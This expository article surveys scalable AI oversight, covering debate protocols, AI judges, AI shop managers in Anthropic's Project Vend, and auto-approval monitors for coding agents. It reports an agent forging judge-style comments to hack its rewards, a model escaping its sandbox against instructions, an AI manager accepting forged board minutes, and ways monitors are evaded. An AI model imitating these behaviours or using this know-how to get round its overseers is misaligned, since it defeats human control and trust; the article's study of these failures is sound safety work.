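This guarantee assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge that never errs. In 2023 Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras weakened the assumption about computing power with doubly-efficient debate. As Elasky and colleagues summarise it, an honest debater then needs only feasible computation, and a dishonest one gains nothing from exponentially more. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, point out that debate still depends on truth being easier to argue for than falsehood, and they list the absence of this condition as one way debate can fail.

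One reason it might be absent is the obfuscated arguments problem, which Beth Barnes described in 2020 after experiments with human debaters at OpenAI. A dishonest debater makes an argument with many steps, at least one of which is false, and nobody can tell which. Suppose exactly one of 100 steps is false. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is wrong, but if it has to attack a single step, it will choose the false one only 1% of the time. The judge will probably examine a sound step, so the dishonest debater will usually win.

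*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) changes what the honest side has to do. One system, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller ones, and the other, the estimator, gives each a probability. The prover must then argue that the estimates are too high or too low, and the debate continues on one of the smaller claims.

The estimator can give each of the 100 steps a 99% chance of being true. If their errors are independent, the chance that all of them are true is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the estimator no longer has to find the false step to doubt the conclusion. To win, the prover would have to show that the estimates are wrong, which it can't do if it doesn't know where the flaw is either.

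The new protocol guarantees that an honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent, but only if the argument is stable, meaning that small changes to the estimates do not change the conclusion. The 100-step argument is very unstable, because its conclusion has a 90% chance of being true if each step is 99.9% likely to be correct, but only a 13% chance if each step is 98% likely. An honest prover therefore has to find a more stable argument, such as one based on several independent pieces of evidence. Some true claims may have no such argument, and the guarantee does not cover them.

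### Judges that lack facts

These theorems don't show how well a real judge does. Researchers have tested that mostly on questions with known answers, and the results depend a good deal on whether the judge lacks facts or ability.

Debate works best when the judge lacks facts that the debaters can quote. Khan and others (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, asked questions about a story that only the debaters could read. The debaters could quote the story, and software marked genuine quotations. AI judges answered 76% of the questions correctly with debate and 48% without help. Human judges answered 88% correctly with debate and 60% without. Elasky and colleagues note that the advantage shrinks when the judge can read the story too, so some of the gain comes from finding evidence rather than from better judgement.

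The usual comparison is consultancy, in which a single system, the consultant, argues for an answer and the judge may question it. In many experiments, researchers assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that human judges in one such experiment made many of their errors because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. Those judges also lacked facts that nobody had a reason to supply.

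Zachary Kenton and others at Google DeepMind extended the comparison to mathematics, coding, logic and images in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024). The judge, a weaker model, could often see the whole problem but was less able to solve it. When the stronger model was assigned an answer to argue for, debate did better than consultancy, but it did not consistently beat asking the judge for its own answer. When the stronger model could choose which answer to argue for, debate had no consistent advantage over consultancy. It did better than consultancy if that model had chosen the wrong answer and worse if it had chosen the right one.

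*No Free Labels* (Krumdick and others, 2025) tested AI judges without any debate. It compared their verdicts with people's ratings of whether 1,200 answers from language models were correct. A judge did badly on the questions it could not have answered itself, although its average looked good. Giving the judge a correct answer written by a person helped a lot. With that reference, a small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, agreed with the human raters more often than the much stronger GPT-4o did with a reference written by a model. The reference made up for the small judge's inability to work out the answer, but nobody has a correct answer to supply for a new plan to reorganise a database.

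### Judges that lack ability

Elasky and colleagues studied judges that had all the facts. A stronger model solved a programming problem or a visual puzzle, and a weaker model, shown both the problem and the solution, judged whether the solution was correct. In the debates, a critic running on the stronger model also examined the solution and could agree or disagree with it.

Each judge's score is its macro-F1, an average of how well it identifies correct answers and how well it identifies incorrect ones. A judge that always says "correct" scores badly. The table compares debate with consultancy, and its last two columns give the share of the judge's correct verdicts for which it had worked something out for itself.

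| Stronger model and judge | Task | Gain from debate (points) | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

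Debate helped in the three pairs where the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge kept checking answers itself. With a simpler prompt, the gain for the largest Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points but remained significant. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge tended to summarise what the critic wrote without checking it.

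The Gemini pair is the best evidence that an overseer can judge work it could not have done. Gemini 3 Flash solved only 12.5% of the puzzles by itself, but with the critic's help it judged Gemini 3.1 Pro's solutions about as well as the critic did. A critic could point to a square where the proposed rule gave the wrong colour, and Gemini 3 Flash could then check that one square.

Most of the benefit came from the critic's first message, and further rounds added almost nothing. In the three pairs where debate helped, it cut the judge's acceptance of wrong answers by 7 to 10 percentage points. At the earlier prices, a critic that raised the database overseer's catch rate by 8 percentage points would save the company $20 per command in misses, so even an expensive critic could be worthwhile. But there were only five pairs, and the ones that benefited were also the more capable ones, so the critic's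 advantage may not fully explain the improvement.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) compared human and AI judges on the same debates. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued about little-known topics in science and technology, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Each judge chose between a true and a false statement before reading a debate and again afterward. The researchers selected the 507 human participants so that about half began with a false belief about the topic.

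Debate raised the human judges' accuracy from 41% to 58%, while accuracy with consultancy was about 50%. The judges mainly lacked facts, and the debates supplied some. Although 58% is not much better than tossing a coin, the judges' confidence was informative. After a debate, they were at least 85% confident in only 28% of their judgements, and 75% of those were right. An overseer that was equally aware of its limits could decide the cases it was confident about and pass on the rest.

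The AI judges knew more to begin with, and most gained little from reading the debates. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be chance. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72% to 47%. It read the same arguments as the other judges but evidently could not weigh them.

Carro and colleagues also instructed some AI judges to hold a false belief, and debate rarely led them to abandon it. For example, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13% to 8% under this instruction. The instruction weakens this result as evidence against debate, because the judges may have kept the belief simply because they were told to.

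### People who expect the machine to be right

Giving a judge more facts does not help if it has already decided whom to believe. In an encouraging early result, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues found in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) that people who could chat with an unreliable AI assistant did substantially better than people without it or the assistant alone. When Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data, they found that on factual questions, people who talked to the assistant for longer were right less often. The successful participants may have answered what they knew and trusted the assistant for the rest, a strategy that works only as long as people know things the assistant does not.

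Recchia and colleagues then tried harder questions, on law, medicine and an invented language called Lojban. In their first study, 192 people talked to a model whose own answers were right 75% of the time. The people's final answers were right 71% of the time, so they would have done better to accept every answer the model gave. They lacked expertise and had no outside sources of facts. Half of them also read arguments for both answers, as in a short debate. This did not improve their accuracy overall, but it helped when the model was wrong.

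In the second study, people could look up the facts they lacked. For each of 48 questions, 106 freelancers read an answer from GPT-4, which was again right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half also received a list, written by GPT-4, of things to look up. Those with the list were right 73% of the time, and those without it 74%. After their research, people in both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. They probably counted each detail they confirmed as support for the whole answer.

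A separate group of ten did the research without seeing any AI answer. They also averaged 73%, and two of them scored higher than all 106 of the others. The group is too small to prove much, but its results suggest that overseers should form their own view before seeing the agent's. The judges in both studies were people, but Recchia and colleagues cite several papers that found confirmation bias in language models too.

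### When the agent learns from the verdicts

A judge that is right nine times in ten might be good enough to block commands. But if its verdicts also serve as rewards in training, they will push the agent toward the cases where the judge is wrong. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, measured this with small models and school mathematics problems. The judges saw each problem and the agent's solution but not the correct answer, and they did not change during training. The table shows the results on problems outside the training set for an agent with half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network).

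| Judge's size (parameters) | Answers accepted, before and after | Answers correct, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 68%, then 100% | 33%, then 9% |
| 3 billion | 57%, then 91% | 33%, then 25% |
| 7 billion | 47%, then 58% | 33%, then 33% |

The smallest of these judges was three times the agent's size, and by the end it accepted everything. Each solution contained all the judges needed to find the mistake, so they failed because they lacked ability. In one case, a slightly larger agent correctly worked out that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures but added these up to 31 instead of 41, and the largest judge accepted the solution.

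As a control, Wang trained the agents on the true answers instead. The larger agent improved by 5 points, so the judge had caused its lack of progress. The smaller agent showed no clear improvement even with the true answers.

Wang's experiments show that an overseer more capable than its agent can still be a bad source of rewards. The judge with 3 billion parameters was fooled about three times sooner than the one with 7 billion, even though it was further ahead of its agent, which had half a billion parameters to the other agent's 1.5 billion. How deeply a judge was fooled depended more clearly on how well it could tell right from wrong answers at the start than on the capability gap between agent and judge, which many researchers expect to matter. With only 12 combinations of agent and judge, Wang could not formally separate the two explanations.

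In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment with much larger models and added a critic. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The judge could solve about 67% of the problems, and the model being trained soon surpassed it. The judge again had the full problem and solution, so it was limited by its ability rather than by missing information.

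When the judge worked alone, the agent's rewards rose while its accuracy fell. The agent learned to insert comments into its solutions that read as if the judge had written them. It did this in about 90% of solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all of them later. The judge's own written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500.

When a critic trained alongside the agent, the judge stayed about as accurate as before, and the agent kept most of what it had learned. The agent's best accuracy was 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% when Kenton and colleagues used the correct answers as rewards, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap between the last two. The stability matters more than the two extra points, because a company without correct answers could not tell when to stop training.

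The method worked only when the length of the critiques was limited. Without a limit, the critic won almost every debate by writing ever longer critiques, which the judge favoured. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but also kept the critic from explaining subtle errors properly. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge so that it could barely reason, the critic began to invent quotations from the agent's solution, and the judge often believed them. Letting the agent reply fixed much of the problem.

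A further test used the correct answers to train the critic. It learned to recognise wrong solutions accurately when that was its only task. But the judge was still hard to convince, and the critic made slow progress when its reward depended on persuading the judge of the truth.

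## AI managers and approvers at work

In most of the experiments on AI judges, the researchers knew the right answers. Companies have also given AI systems authority over other AI systems, and sometimes over people, on tasks where nobody knew the right answers in advance. One of the best-documented cases took place at a snack shop.

### An AI chief executive for an AI shopkeeper

In 2025 the AI company Anthropic let a version of its language model Claude, nicknamed Claudius, run a small shop in its San Francisco office. Anthropic's partner in the project was Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over the messaging service Slack. In the first phase it ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7 and lost money. Anthropic reported that staff talked it into discounts and that it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid.

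Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the project's second phase, in which the company moved Claudius to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later to 4.5, gave it better tools and put another AI agent above it as the shop's "CEO". The staff named this agent Seymour Cash, and it ran on the same underlying model as Claudius. Cash had the power to direct Claudius as well as to block its decisions. It set targets, such as selling 100 items in a week or making no sales at a loss, and Claudius had to report back. Cash also announced that every financial decision needed its approval and that no price could leave a margin below 50%.

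After Cash arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items by half. Cash refused more than a hundred requests from Claudius to treat a customer leniently, but it granted about eight times as many, an approval rate of about 89%. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. A 20% discount on a $10 item costs the shop $2, whereas a refund costs it $10, so one extra refund cancels out the savings from five avoided discounts.

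The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reports that the shop made steady weekly profits from October 2025. But Anthropic had changed the models, tools and instructions over the same months, so the profits are weak evidence that Cash, the CEO, helped. Anthropic suspects that the shop made money despite Cash.

One request shows how little Cash added as an overseer. An engineer asked Claudius for a contract to buy a large amount of onions in January at a price fixed now. Cash praised the idea and drew up terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound. If the January price was higher, the shop would pay the customer the difference, and if it was lower, the customer would pay the shop. Neither agent noticed the problem until another employee told them that the Onion Futures Act, a 1958 US law, bans such contracts. Cash then cancelled the plan. Anthropic concluded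 that Cash shared many of Claudius's blind spots, which made sense because the two agents had the same underlying model. They also shared odd habits, and on some mornings the staff found that they had spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence".

### The forged board decision

In November 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs set up a similar shop in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom. The Journal's Joanna Stern described the result in an article that To Vima republished. The first version of Claudius ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and had no manager. Nearly 70 journalists joined the chat, and within days Claudius had given away almost all its stock. It ended up more than $1,000 in the red.

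After a week, Anthropic switched to Sonnet 4.5 and added Seymour Cash. Cash ended the free promotion, and for a while Claudius refused price cuts and special orders. Then Katherine Long, a reporter, gave Claudius a forged document in which the business's legal purpose included fun for the newspaper's staff, along with forged minutes of a board meeting. According to the minutes, the board had suspended Cash's power to approve decisions and all sales for profit. Claudius told Cash, who discussed it with Claudius and accepted it, apparently without checking with anyone else, and everything became free again.

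Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that Claudius may have failed because a full context window made it easier to lose track of its goals and rules. The context window is the text a model can take into account at one time. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team behind the trial, added that this version had fewer guardrails than the models Anthropic's customers use.

### What each decision lacked

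Claudius made other mistakes that people had to correct. When an employee reported shoplifting, it tried to hire the employee as a guard at $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage. Claudius also had no authority to hire anyone. Before Cash started as CEO, the staff voted on a name for the CEO. One of them claimed, without evidence, that a whole department had voted for the same name. Claudius believed the claim and eventually announced that an employee named Mihir was the real CEO.

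These failures had different causes, and the table shows what seems to have been missing in each.

| Failure | What was mainly missing |
|---|---|
| Cash replaced discounts with refunds and credits | A world model that predicts the effect on revenue |
| Cash granted eight lenient requests for each one it refused | Resistance to pressure |
| Cash backed the onion contract | A fact, the law of 1958 |
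| Claudius offered a guard $10 an hour | Facts about the minimum wage and its own authority |
| Claudius announced Mihir's election | The true vote count, and a world model that separates naming a CEO from choosing one |
| Cash accepted the forged board decision | Facts about who controlled the business, and resistance to pressure |

Anthropic suspects that many of the problems came from training the models to be helpful, which led them to make business decisions like a friend who wants to be nice. This would best explain the lenient approvals. It would also mean that adding a manager with the same training helps little against pressure, because the manager would give in to the same appeals.

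The categories overlap. A language model's training data probably includes information about the Onion Futures Act, so Cash may have had that information but failed to connect it with the contract. A more capable model might have made the connection, but no model could tell from the minutes alone whether a board had really met. Cash needed a way to ask the owners and a rule requiring it to ask them before giving up its authority.

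### A manager of human staff

Andon Labs has since given an AI manager authority over people. In April 2026 it opened Andon Market, a boutique in San Francisco run by an agent named Luna with $100,000 to spend. SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) reports that Luna used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and forgot to schedule anyone for the opening day. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* reports that four months later, Luna had approved every time-off request, even when this left nobody to open the shop. It had also excused 27 late arrivals and was down $62,000.

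In August Luna recommended dismissing an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. The Free Press Journal's *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* explains that Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier and then lost track of it. Luna made the recommendation only after Andon Labs asked it to search its memory for the policies and consider whether the employee was still a good fit. People reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

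Luna was as lenient as Cash, although it used a newer model and the requests came from people. An AI manager can therefore be lenient even when it isn't talking to a copy of itself. These are single trials, all with Claude models, so they can show how an AI manager fails but not how often. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the Seymour Cash arrangement with a newer model.

### Automatic approval of coding agents

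Many programmers use AI overseers for the narrower job of deciding what coding agents may do. These agents write software and run commands on a programmer's computer, and by default they ask permission first. Users of Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, approve well over 90% of its requests. Anthropic and OpenAI have both built AI overseers to answer most of these requests, and both have published the overseers' error rates.

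Anthropic introduced its version, auto mode, in March 2026. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how it handles each action.

1. Low-risk actions, such as reading a file, go ahead at once.
2. For the rest, an overseer running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt.
3. If the quick answer is to block, the same model reasons about the case at length and may change the verdict.
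4. If the action stays blocked, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, a person takes over.

OpenAI's agent Codex works inside a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer. A separate agent called Auto-review, running on GPT-5.4, judges any action that would reach outside the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions within OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three. The designers separated the two roles because an agent under pressure to finish its task tends to treat approval as an obstacle.

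The table gives the rates the developers published in March and April. An overeager action goes further than the user wanted, and a prompt injection is an instruction an attacker has hidden in a file or web page to hijack the agent.

| Developer | Test cases | Misses | False blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 52 real overeager actions | 17% | – |
| Anthropic | 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 5.7% | – |
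| Anthropic | 10,000 real actions | – | 0.4% |
| OpenAI | Artificial overeager actions | 9.7% | – |
| OpenAI | Artificial prompt injections | 0.7% | – |
| OpenAI | Real requests that users had approved | – | 0.9% |

The two companies used different cases, so the table cannot show whose overseer is better. OpenAI's 0.9% is a rate of false blocks only if the users were right to approve those requests. Anthropic calls its 17% miss rate "the honest number" because it comes from actions the agent really attempted, but it is based on only about nine misses.

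In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the overseer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. The overseer's world model was good enough to predict the damage, but the overseer misjudged what the user wanted. Sometimes only the user knows that, so the overseer has to ask.

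Trębacz and colleagues report that more powerful models were better at recognising risks and users' intentions. They also acknowledge that testers misled Auto-review into approving commands, and they do not claim that it protects against an agent that strategically hides its aims.

With its reasoning stage, Anthropic's overseer blocks far fewer harmless actions but misses more overeager ones. The quick answers alone missed only 6.6% of overeager actions but blocked 8.5% of harmless ones. Using the earlier figures for the invented database company, with one harmful command in 200, errors would cost about $25 per command with the quick answers alone and about $43 with the full system. The reasoning stage would save money only if fewer than about one command in 640 was harmful, which may well be true of ordinary programming.

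### Compared with whom?

In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) justifies this with an experiment on 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the organisers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, while auto mode's rate stayed flat.

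The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. The planted commands were also more clearly dangerous than overeager actions, which look like reasonable problem-solving. Even so, the decline over a session is consistent with reviewers getting bored. Auto mode looks like a good replacement for someone who approves everything out of habit. Anthropic concedes that it is arguably a step backwards for someone who reads each request carefully, and still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

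An outside test produced much worse results. According to BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, in 128 systems administration scenarios auto mode let through 81% of the actions that exceeded the agent's authority and wrongly blocked 19.8% of the others. BestHub's article is a second-hand summary, and another Claude model first judged which actions were excessive, with people verifying its judgements. But the gap between 17% and 81% is a reason not to assume that a miss rate measured on one kind of work applies to another.

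### Monitoring sequences of actions

These overseers mostly decide about one action at a time. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) explains why the company found this insufficient. OpenAI had given some of its staff access to a model designed to work on its own for very long periods. In one test, the model was told to post results only to Slack, but the public project it was working on asked for results on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox to post them there. Earlier models had given up at that point. In another incident, each step could look acceptable by itself, but nobody would have approved the overall outcome.

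OpenAI paused the model's use, turned the incidents into tests and trained the model to remember instructions over long tasks. It also built a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. When OpenAI replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and the company judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards. This is encouraging, but the record is short and OpenAI gave no miss rate.

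The database company could have the same problem without any evasion. Suppose that on Monday the agent shortens how long the company keeps backups, to save storage, and on Thursday it deletes a table. An overseer could reasonably allow either command, but together they leave no backup from which to restore the table. To see this, the overseer has to remember Monday's command and predict the combined effect of the two. Monitoring sequences therefore requires more understanding than judging single commands, and much more reading. The overseer may also recognise a pattern only after the first steps have taken effect, so the company still needs a check before each irreversible action.

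In the system card, or safety report, for its model GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes the model's own alignment, rather than monitoring, as the main way to avoid harm from misaligned behaviour, and says that nothing can substitute for it. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a post on LessWrong, quotes the passage and argues that OpenAI plays down how much harder its models have become to monitor.

### What correlated errors do to a check

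Anthropic attributed Cash's failures to blind spots that the overseer and agent shared. Suppose instead that their errors were independent, with the agent getting 5% of cases wrong and the overseer misjudging 10%. The overseer would then misjudge 10% of the cases that the agent got wrong, so both would be wrong in 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5% of cases, and the overseer would remove nine-tenths of the agent's errors.

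Correlation measures how far the errors coincide. It is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they fall on exactly the same cases. With error rates a and b and correlation r, the share of cases in which both are wrong is

ab + r√(a(1 − a)b(1 − b)).

If r is 0.5, this comes to 0.005 + 0.5 × 0.0654, or about 3.8%. The overseer now reduces the error rate only from 5% to 3.8%, which removes about a quarter of the agent's errors.

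| Correlation | Both wrong | Agent's errors removed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 90% | 10% |
| 0.2 | 1.8% | 64% | 8.6% |
| 0.5 | 3.8% | 25% | 6.6% |
| 0.69 (the maximum here) | 5.0% | 0% | 5.3% |

The overseer is right 90% of the time in every row. The correlated overseer looks better in daily use because more of its errors fall on cases the agent also gets wrong, so it blocks harmless work less often. A company that judged overseers by the number of complaints would prefer the one that catches none of the agent's errors.

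### How similar the models' errors are

Language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Errors were more alike among models from the same company, and also among more accurate models, even those from different companies. When models were used to judge others, they overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from their own company, because a judge marks a wrong answer as right if it would have given the same answer.

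Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of similarity that corrects for accuracy, since two good models will agree on most questions simply because both are right. Their measure is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

where chance agreement is how often two independent models of the same accuracy would agree. For example, take two models that each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. By chance, both are right 64% of the time and both choose the same wrong answer 1.3% of the time, which makes 65.3%. If they actually agree on 80% of the questions, κ is about 0.42. The full version uses the probabilities that the models give to each option instead of just their final choices.

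Goel and colleagues had nine models judge answers from 39 models without seeing the correct answers. Judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this correlation arose because the more similar models were often more accurate. After the researchers corrected for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. One Qwen judge rated a small Qwen model 71% correct and a larger Llama model 67%. But the Llama model had done better on the multiple-choice version of the test, scoring 51% to the Qwen model's 41%.

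One study compared 130 models of different ability and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. If this continues, people will rely more on AI overseers as errors become harder to find, while the overseers become more likely to make the same errors as the agents they supervise. The study shows a correlation, not a cause, and it measured similarity only on multiple-choice questions. A direct test of the effect would require making a model less similar to others without making it worse, and nobody knows how to do that.

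The newest measurements suggest that AI judges still make many of the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked AI judges which of two answers was better. Among ten judges made from five small open models, the average correlation between errors was 0.21. These ten carried about as much information as 3.5 independent judges, according to the formula n / (1 + (n − 1)r), where n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. Three of the leading models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were right about 92% of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. They made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would, and the three carried about as much information as 1.4 independent judges.

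### Different models

If two copies of a model share blind spots, choosing an overseer from another developer may help less than a company would hope. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.42 among leading models from different companies, about the same as the 0.40 among three Google models.

Adding a judge of a different design may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared language models with two "decision models", which return probabilities for a fixed set of answers and write no text. When one decision model, Jev, was confident and wrong, the language models made the same error 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if the errors had been independent. Using Jev first and passing its uncertain cases to a language model raised accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge, though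 it saved a good deal of money. Some of the shared "errors" may be faults in the human ratings used as the right answers, but the small gain is still discouraging for anyone who hopes to fix a judge by adding another.

Combining strong and weak models looks more promising. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, the errors of leading models and small open ones had a correlation of only 0.07, but the small models were right just 66% of the time. If the agent again errs on 5% of cases, an overseer with the leading models' accuracy and a correlation of 0.56 with the agent would remove about 26% of its errors and block 4.5% of its harmless actions. An overseer with the small models' accuracy and a correlation of 0.07 would remove 52% of the errors and block 33% of the harmless actions. These figures are only an illustration, because Hossain and colleagues measured correlations between judges, not between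 an overseer and its agent. The figures suggest using a weak, dissimilar model to raise alarms that something more accurate then examines, and not to block actions by itself.

Votes show the same trade-off. On general questions, the three leading models scored 93.3% by majority vote, while a panel of six leading and five small models scored 91.5%. On safety questions, where the leading models did less well, the mixed panel scored higher, at 71.3% to 68.0%.

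### Different information

An overseer that runs on the same model as the agent can still reach a different conclusion if it has different information, and the most useful information comes from a source other than the agent. Cash learned about the supposed board decision from Claudius, the agent it was meant to supervise, so it received the same false information as Claudius, who had been deceived by a forgery.

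Anthropic built auto mode partly on this principle. The overseer sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its commands. When Anthropic also showed it these, the overseer did worse on the overeager actions, probably because the agent's explanations influenced its verdicts.

Anthropic later gave the overseer more facts about its surroundings, such as whether a destination is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the changes with artificial attacks, including some that Anthropic had never seen. On the unseen attacks, the improved overseer caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. OpenAI similarly found that an AI system for reviewing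 software changes caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when it could read the whole project and run the code, instead of seeing only the changed lines.

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, found that models are less likely to report a risky action when it appears as their own earlier turn in a conversation than when a user presents it in a new conversation. Telling the model that it had written the action did not by itself have this effect. A company can therefore easily avoid this leniency by starting a new conversation for each check. Khullar and colleagues add that developers often test monitors on fixed examples and not on the monitors' own actions, which can make monitors look more reliable than they are in use.

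As with the dependency records for "customers_old", new facts help only if the overseer draws the right conclusion from them.

### Fixed procedures

A procedure can catch an error that both models make, because it does not depend on either of them noticing it. In Project Vend, Anthropic counted procedures among its most effective changes. Claudius had to look up prices and delivery times before quoting them to a customer, and the inventory system always showed what Claudius had paid for an item. Claudius then quoted higher prices and longer waits, but they were more realistic. Anthropic compared such procedures to bureaucracy, which helps a company remember past mistakes.

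The procedure has to be stored outside the overseer's memory. Luna had a written attendance policy and forgot it for months. A calendar program could have counted late arrivals and messaged Luna after the third without understanding staff or shops. Cash announced its minimum margin of 50% in a message, and the shop at some point sold its own branded hats at a loss of about 50%. A simple monitor can enforce spending limits, and if Anthropic had similarly built the minimum margin into the checkout software, neither agent could have sold below it.

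Anthropic now designs auto mode's overseer never to approve sending private data outside the company, even if the user asks. To send it, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Under this rule, the overseer no longer has to judge whether the user really agreed, which is the question it most often got wrong. It still has to recognise when a command would send private data outside the company, so it still needs some understanding.

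People can only write procedures for mistakes they expect, and probably nobody at Anthropic would have written one about onion contracts. A more general rule, that a person must approve any kind of contract the shop has not made before, would have stopped this one and required only one message to the staff.

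## Chains and hierarchies of AI overseers

A company that doubts its overseer can put a second AI system above it, and a third above that. Nested oversight is any arrangement in which every overseer has an overseer of its own, or approves the next, stronger one. In a chain, people check a first system that they can understand, it checks a slightly stronger one, and so on until the last system is far more capable than the people who started the chain. In a standing hierarchy, all the systems work at the same time, with many agents at the bottom, overseers above them, and perhaps a single overseer at the top that reads reports.

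A chain of overseers works only if every check succeeds, because a system that wrongly passes its check becomes the next checker. If each of three checks succeeds 90% of the time, the chain succeeds about 73% of the time. In a hierarchy, only one layer needs to notice a harmful action. Three layers that each catch 90% of harmful actions would together miss only 0.1% of them if their errors were independent. This large advantage also depends on every layer having the facts, which the upper layers usually lack.

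### Chains in which each system vouches for the next

The researcher Stuart Armstrong called his version of the chain "Chaining God". In his proposal, people might never understand the most advanced system well enough to trust it, but they could understand the first system, which would verify the second. Each system could be only a limited improvement on the one before, because otherwise its predecessor could not understand it. Armstrong accepted that this would be slow and would give up much of what a less restricted system might achieve, and he listed several ways it might never work.

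In 2018, Paul Christiano and others proposed iterated amplification, which applies the idea to training. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* summarises it as building a training signal for a hard question out of answers to easier ones.

1. A person splits a hard question into easier ones.
2. Copies of the current model answer these, and the person combines the answers.
3. Developers train a new model to give the combined answer directly.
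4. The person uses copies of the new model to tackle harder questions, and the cycle repeats.

Jan Leike and others proposed recursive reward modelling, which Recchia and colleagues describe as using better and better reward models to help train more and more powerful systems.

Some understanding can be lost at each stage. Suppose the invented company wants to know whether it can safely reorganise its customer tables. A person might split this into questions about which programs read each table, what format they expect and which of them run every night. If nobody asks about programs that run once a year, the combined answer will leave out the accounts department's January report, even if every smaller answer is correct. Some work is also hard to split, because each part depends on fully understanding the parts before it. Ought, a research non-profit, had disappointing results when it tried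 dividing difficult work among people in roughly this way. The new model then learns from the combined answers, including their mistakes, and it can also learn to exploit those mistakes, as Wang's experiments with small judges showed.

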